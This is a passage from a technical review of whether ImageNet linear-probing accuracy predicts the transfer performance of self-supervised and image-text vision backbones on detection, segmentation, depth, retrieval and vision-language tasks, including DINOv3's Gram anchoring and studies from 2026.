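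The two detection rows suggest that ImageNet accuracy doesn't fully capture how precisely a model can locate objects. A detector draws a box around each object and names it. The loose test accepts a box if its overlap with the correct box is at least 50% of the area the two cover together, while the tight test requires 75%. Both tests depend on naming the object, but the tight test depends more on locating it precisely, and its correlation with ImageNet accuracy is only half as strong.

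The correlation disappeared on skin lesions. MoCo, second from bottom on ImageNet, scored 53.8%, while SwAV, the best self-supervised model on ImageNet, scored 47.1%. Ericsson and colleagues suggest this is because the images consist of texture without clear objects. Lost colour information can't be the main cause, because the supervised model scored only 48.8%, even though they found that supervised features preserve colour better than self-supervised ones.

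The segmentation correlation of 0.19 probably understates the link among self-supervised models, because it appears to include the supervised model, which ranked first on ImageNet and second from last in segmentation. Recalculating from the published scores of the other 13 models gives a correlation of about 0.5. Their rank correlation is still only about 0.2, partly because eight of the segmentation scores lie within half a percentage point of each other. With so few models, the 95% interval for the 0.5 correlation is roughly −0.1 to 0.8. Ericsson and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole network for segmentation, so this result provides little evidence about frozen features.

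Higher ImageNet accuracy was also associated with better-calibrated predictions. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80%. For linear classifiers on the new datasets, calibration error had a correlation of −0.77 with ImageNet accuracy. Rescaling the predicted probabilities after training, a standard correction, weakened the correlation to −0.59.

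### Rankings of 26 models

Marks and colleagues asked which ImageNet test best predicts how models rank on other datasets. They tested 26 models, including vision transformers and masked models, on 11 classification datasets using k-NN, linear probing and fine-tuning.

Linear probing on ImageNet was the best predictor on average across datasets and tests, with a rank correlation of 0.85. For roughly bell-shaped data, this means it orders about 83% of model pairs correctly. k-NN on ImageNet was almost as good, at 0.84, and the two methods ranked the models nearly identically (0.99) when both used normalised features. A difference of 0.01 is not meaningful with 26 models, so k-NN predicts equally well with about a fiftieth of the GPU time.

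The best test depends on what the user will do with the backbone. Fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels was better than linear probing at predicting which models would do best after fine-tuning on a new dataset. Marks and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their probes normalised the features and their fine-tuning runs did not, so few-label fine-tuning was more like fine-tuning on the new datasets. The new datasets were also smaller than ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them took relatively few steps, as it does with 10% of the labels. Both reasons concern the training procedure, so a different test may predict best for a user who fine-tunes for longer or normalises the features.

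Accuracy after full fine-tuning on ImageNet was a poor predictor of performance on other datasets. Its rank correlation with k-NN accuracy on datasets with new classes was 0.62, compared with 0.95 for linear probing accuracy. Several models had almost the same fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet but very different fine-tuned accuracy on other datasets. Heavy retraining on 1.28 million labelled images probably hides differences between backbones that reappear when there are fewer labels.

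### New classes and new styles

Some of the 11 datasets contain photographs of new classes, such as bird species. Others keep ImageNet's classes but change the style, for example to paintings and sketches. ImageNet rankings carried over well to new classes, both broad families and single species, but noticeably less well to new styles.

Marks and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a simple explanation is that backbones can reach the same score on photographs by using different cues. Suppose two backbones recognise cats equally well in photographs, one mainly from fur and the other mainly from outline. They would tie on ImageNet, and probably do about equally well on photographs of foxes, which also have both fur and an outline. A pencil drawing has no fur, so the first backbone would do worse on drawings. A user couldn't predict this from the ImageNet scores, because ImageNet's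 validation images are nearly all photographs.

Results from Siméoni and colleagues fit this account. DINOv2 leads Franca by 2.5 points on ImageNet's validation photographs but by 13.5 points on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and similar images.

Rankings carry over better than scores because much of what makes a dataset easy or hard affects every model, such as the number of classes, the number of labelled images and the similarity between classes. These factors can change every model's accuracy without changing the ranking, but predicting a score requires knowing how much they change it. For example, in Ericsson and colleagues' tests, a linear classifier on SwAV's features scored 75.3% on ImageNet, 54.0% on aircraft and 94.6% on flowers. ImageNet accuracy can help a user shortlist backbones, but the user needs labelled images from their own task to check whether the best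 one is good enough.

### A linear probe for every patch

None of Marks and colleagues' datasets requires a model to locate anything. An evaluator can test localization with dense linear probing, which applies a linear probe to each patch token instead of to one vector for the whole image.

1. Run the image through the frozen backbone and keep all the patch tokens. An image of 512 by 512 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives a grid of 32 by 32, or 1,024 tokens.
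2. Apply the same linear classifier to every token, which gives each patch a score for every class.
3. Enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the image and give each pixel its highest-scoring class.
4. Compare the predicted pixels P_c for each class c with the labelled pixels Y_c.

The usual score is the intersection over union (IoU), averaged over the classes to give the mean IoU:

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{|P_c \cap Y_c|}{|P_c \cup Y_c|}$$

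Suppose a dog covers 400 pixels and the probe labels 500 pixels "dog", 350 of them correctly. Together the two regions cover 550 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 350/550, or 64%. ADE20k, a common dataset for this test, has 150 classes covering both objects and surroundings such as sky. For depth estimation, the linear layer predicts each patch's distance from the camera, and the score is the typical size of the error.

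### Better classification, worse segmentation

Siméoni and colleagues ran both kinds of probe throughout the pretraining of DINOv3, their 7-billion-parameter model. One linear classifier used the CLS token to classify ImageNet, and the other used patch tokens to segment PASCAL VOC. ImageNet accuracy kept rising over the million training steps, but segmentation performance peaked after about 200,000 steps and then declined, ending below its early level. They found the same divergence in a model with about 1 billion parameters, although its segmentation performance fell less.

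To find the cause, they compared patch tokens within an image. After 200,000 steps, a patch was similar mainly to patches with related content. By 600,000 steps, it was also similar to many unrelated ones. The patch tokens also moved closer to the CLS token during training, so each carried more information about the whole image and less that was specific to its own location. The lengths of the patch vectors stayed stable, which rules out an older problem in which a few patches have abnormally long vectors.

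Such a drift could hurt segmentation and leave classification untouched. Suppose one feature is +1 for dog and −1 for lawn, both for single patches and for whole photographs. Some photographs are mainly of a dog and others mainly of a lawn, but each has patches of both. Each patch token is a weighted average of the patch's own content, with weight 1 − t, and the whole photograph's content, with weight t.

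| Patch | Main subject | Feature at t = 0.4 | Feature at t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | 1 | 1 |
| Lawn | Dog | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dog | Lawn | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Lawn | Lawn | −1 | −1 |

A boundary at zero separates dog patches from lawn patches at t = 0.4, but no boundary separates them at t = 0.6, because lawn patches in dog photographs then have higher values than dog patches in lawn photographs. The whole-image feature remains +1 or −1 throughout, so a classifier that uses it makes no mistakes.

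Moving patch features towards the CLS token doesn't necessarily lower segmentation accuracy. If the whole-image content had its own directions in feature space, a linear classifier could give them zero weight and segment as well as before. The drop in segmentation accuracy suggests that the whole-image content displaces or interferes with local content, as it does in the one-feature example.

### Sixteen methods with the same problem

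Other models show this decline too. In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) found it in 16 self-supervised methods with various losses and architectures. It appeared both when they fine-tuned the backbone and when they froze it. A mismatch between pretraining and test images can't fully explain the decline, because DINO's mean IoU still fell by 4.0% from its peak when they both pretrained and tested it on COCO.

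Dai and colleagues identify two causes. In MoCo v3, the patch features collapsed into fewer directions. In DINO, patches of different classes became less distinct. Their analysis starts from a classifier that assigns each patch feature z to the class with the nearest average feature, μ_k. This classifier is linear, as expanding the squared distance shows:

$$\|z - \mu_k\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\mu_k^\top z + \|\mu_k\|^2$$

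The first term is the same for every class, so only the linear part affects the choice. The best linear probe can't have a higher error rate than this classifier, which does well when each class is compact and far from the others.

This gives a way to choose a checkpoint without labels. Dai and colleagues group the patch features of a batch into clusters and calculate

$$\text{DSE} = M_{\text{inter}} - M_{\text{intra}} + \lambda M_{\text{dim}}$$

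where M_inter is the average distance from a patch to the nearest centre of another cluster, M_intra measures how widely each cluster spreads, and M_dim is the effective rank of the patch features. The constant λ puts the rank on the same scale as the other two terms. Selecting checkpoints by this measure improved mean IoU by 3.0% on average across the 16 methods and four benchmarks. The procedure keeps up to three checkpoints, so a developer who needs just one still has to choose among them.

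Label-free measures designed for whole images correlated negatively with dense performance in these experiments. That makes sense if they track image classification, which kept improving as segmentation got worse.

### Anchoring the patch similarities

Siméoni and colleagues used a method they call Gram anchoring to repair DINOv3's patch features, which had become less distinct during training. They kept a copy of the network from before this happened and added a loss term that trains the current network to reproduce that copy's pattern of similarities between patches.

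For an image with P patches, let X_S be the matrix whose P rows are the current network's patch features, each scaled to length one, and let X_G be the same for the early copy. The matrix X_S X_Sᵀ, called a Gram matrix, then contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. The new loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two Gram matrices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\| X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\|_F^2$$

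For example, an image might have two patches on a dog and one on a lawn. In the early copy, the dog patches have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the lawn patch. In the current network, these similarities have risen to 0.95 and 0.7. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is 2 × (0.05² + 0.6² + 0.6²), or about 1.45. Nearly all of it comes from the similarity between dog and lawn, so training mostly pushes the dog patches away from the lawn patch.

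The loss constrains only the similarities between patches, so the network can keep learning and its features can move away from their old values. For example, rotating all the patch features together leaves every similarity unchanged.

Siméoni and colleagues added the loss only after a million steps, and results on dense tasks improved within the next 10,000. They got further gains by running the early copy on images of twice the width and height, then shrinking its grid of features to the normal size, which smooths out noise. The table gives their results.

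| Version | ImageNet linear accuracy (%) | ADE20k mean IoU (%) | NYUv2 depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Gram anchoring | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Copy from step 200,000, normal resolution | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Copy from step 200,000, double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Copy from step 100,000, double resolution | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

The extra training steps probably don't explain the gains, because continued training had been making segmentation worse. A copy of the model from step 1,000,000, when its patches were already less distinct, also worked less well as a reference. These results are better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the original trends, because changing the similarities between patches also changed segmentation.

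Meanwhile, ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is equivalent to 100 validation images. A developer who chose among these four versions by linear probing on ImageNet would have picked the one with the worst segmentation and depth scores.

### Perception Encoder against DINOv3

The reversal is larger between models from different families. Perception Encoder, an image-text model, has higher ImageNet accuracy than DINOv3 but does much worse on segmentation, depth and retrieval. The table gives results for six of the models that Siméoni and colleagues tested. Oxford-Hard is the hard version of the Oxford landmark retrieval test, scored by mean average precision. All figures are percentages except depth error.

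| Model | ImageNet, linear | iNaturalist 2021, linear | ADE20k, linear | NYUv2 depth error, linear | Oxford-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 87.0 | 38.9 | 0.590 | 32.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 82.7 | 42.7 | 0.494 | 25.1 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 55.9 | 0.309 | 60.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 49.5 | 0.372 | 58.2 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 74.1 | 42.7 | 0.466 | 31.2 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 70.6 | 46.3 | 0.445 | 14.3 |

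Among the four self-supervised models, ImageNet accuracy is still a fair guide. It ranks them in the same order as iNaturalist and Oxford-Hard do, and on the dense tasks only Web-DINO and Franca swap places. The two image-text models, however, have the highest ImageNet accuracy and the largest depth errors. As with Ericsson and colleagues' supervised model, ImageNet accuracy is a weaker predictor when the models compared were trained in different ways. Even among self-supervised models, the size of a gap on ImageNet is a poor guide to its size on other tasks, since DINOv2 leads Web-DINO by 1.4 points on ImageNet and by 27 on Oxford-Hard.

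The segmentation and depth probes are linear, like the classification probe, so a linear classifier's failure to capture nonlinear information can't by itself explain why the order changes. Perception Encoder's patch features might still hold dense information that a stronger readout could use, but the table shows that a linear readout can get much more of it from DINOv3's features.

Another possible explanation is that ImageNet probing uses a single vector for the whole image. A model can score well if that vector encodes the object's class, whether or not its patch tokens encode where the object is. This would explain the segmentation and depth results, but not Perception Encoder trailing DINOv3 by 28 points on Oxford-Hard, because that retrieval test also uses one vector per image.

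An ImageNet classifier should put all churches in the same class, but a search for a particular church has to distinguish it from the others. Captions often name a kind of building without the details that identify it, so image-text training may do little to preserve those details. Retrieval, like k-NN, also depends on feature scale, so Perception Encoder's vector might contain the details in directions that barely affect cosine similarity. Training a linear layer on landmark labels before the search would help show whether the details are missing or badly scaled.

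Siméoni and colleagues also trained a four-layer attentive probe on patch features from video frames to recognise human actions in Kinetics-400. Perception Encoder scored 87.9% and DINOv3 87.8%. So Perception Encoder's patch tokens contain plenty of information about what is happening, at least for a powerful probe. Its weakness in segmentation seems to have more to do with where that information is located.

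The training target appears to matter more here than the architecture. PEspatial, a version of Perception Encoder trained to imitate the segmentation model SAM 2, reaches 49.3% on ADE20k, 10.4 points above the version in the table. The dense probes used only the last layer, which in an image-text model is close to the caption-matching loss, so an earlier layer might also have given Perception Encoder a better score.

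### Other predictors in 2026

A test that compares patches might predict performance on dense tasks better than ImageNet accuracy does. *SOCO* (2026) proposes semantic correspondence, in which a model matches the same part on two objects of the same kind, such as the front wheels of two bicycles. The test uses frozen features and requires no training. Across 37 vision models, the correspondence score correlated more strongly than ImageNet k-NN accuracy with performance on every other task in the paper, including dense geometric and semantic ones.

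The advantage remained among 17 self-supervised models designed for dense features, so it doesn't only reflect the contrast between models built for dense tasks and models built for whole images. *SOCO* used k-NN rather than linear probing for its ImageNet score. The two methods ranked models almost identically in Marks and colleagues' study, so linear probing would probably also have done worse, though that study included no models of the newest generation.

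Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are now a major use for these backbones. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) found that linear probing scores only partly explained how well complete vision-language models performed. A ViT-Base did better than a ViT-Small in linear probing but gave a worse vision-language model overall. The three larger versions of MaxViT, a network that combines convolution with attention, also beat the smallest in probing but were worse at locating objects. Backbones trained for dense tasks sometimes improved the full model despite lower probing scores. Some of the backbones were trained on class labels, so the link could be stronger among purely self-supervised ones.

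*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* gives more controlled evidence, because its researchers trained every part of their models themselves on common data. They pretrained a 0.4-billion-parameter image backbone by several methods, including self-supervision and caption matching, and then trained it further together with a language model. More pretraining raised the backbone's ImageNet accuracy but not the average score on 16 sets of questions about images, even when the researchers ignored the compute used for pretraining. A randomly initialized backbone did about as well as the pretrained ones with the same amount of joint training.

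The setup behind this result is closer to fine-tuning than to using a frozen backbone. Joint training updates the backbone's weights, so the backbone can learn whatever the questions require, even if its pretraining was weak. Pretraining and joint training also share a limited compute budget. With a language model of 1.7 billion parameters, using up to 15% of the total compute to pretrain the backbone made little difference to the final scores, while using 60% clearly lowered them.
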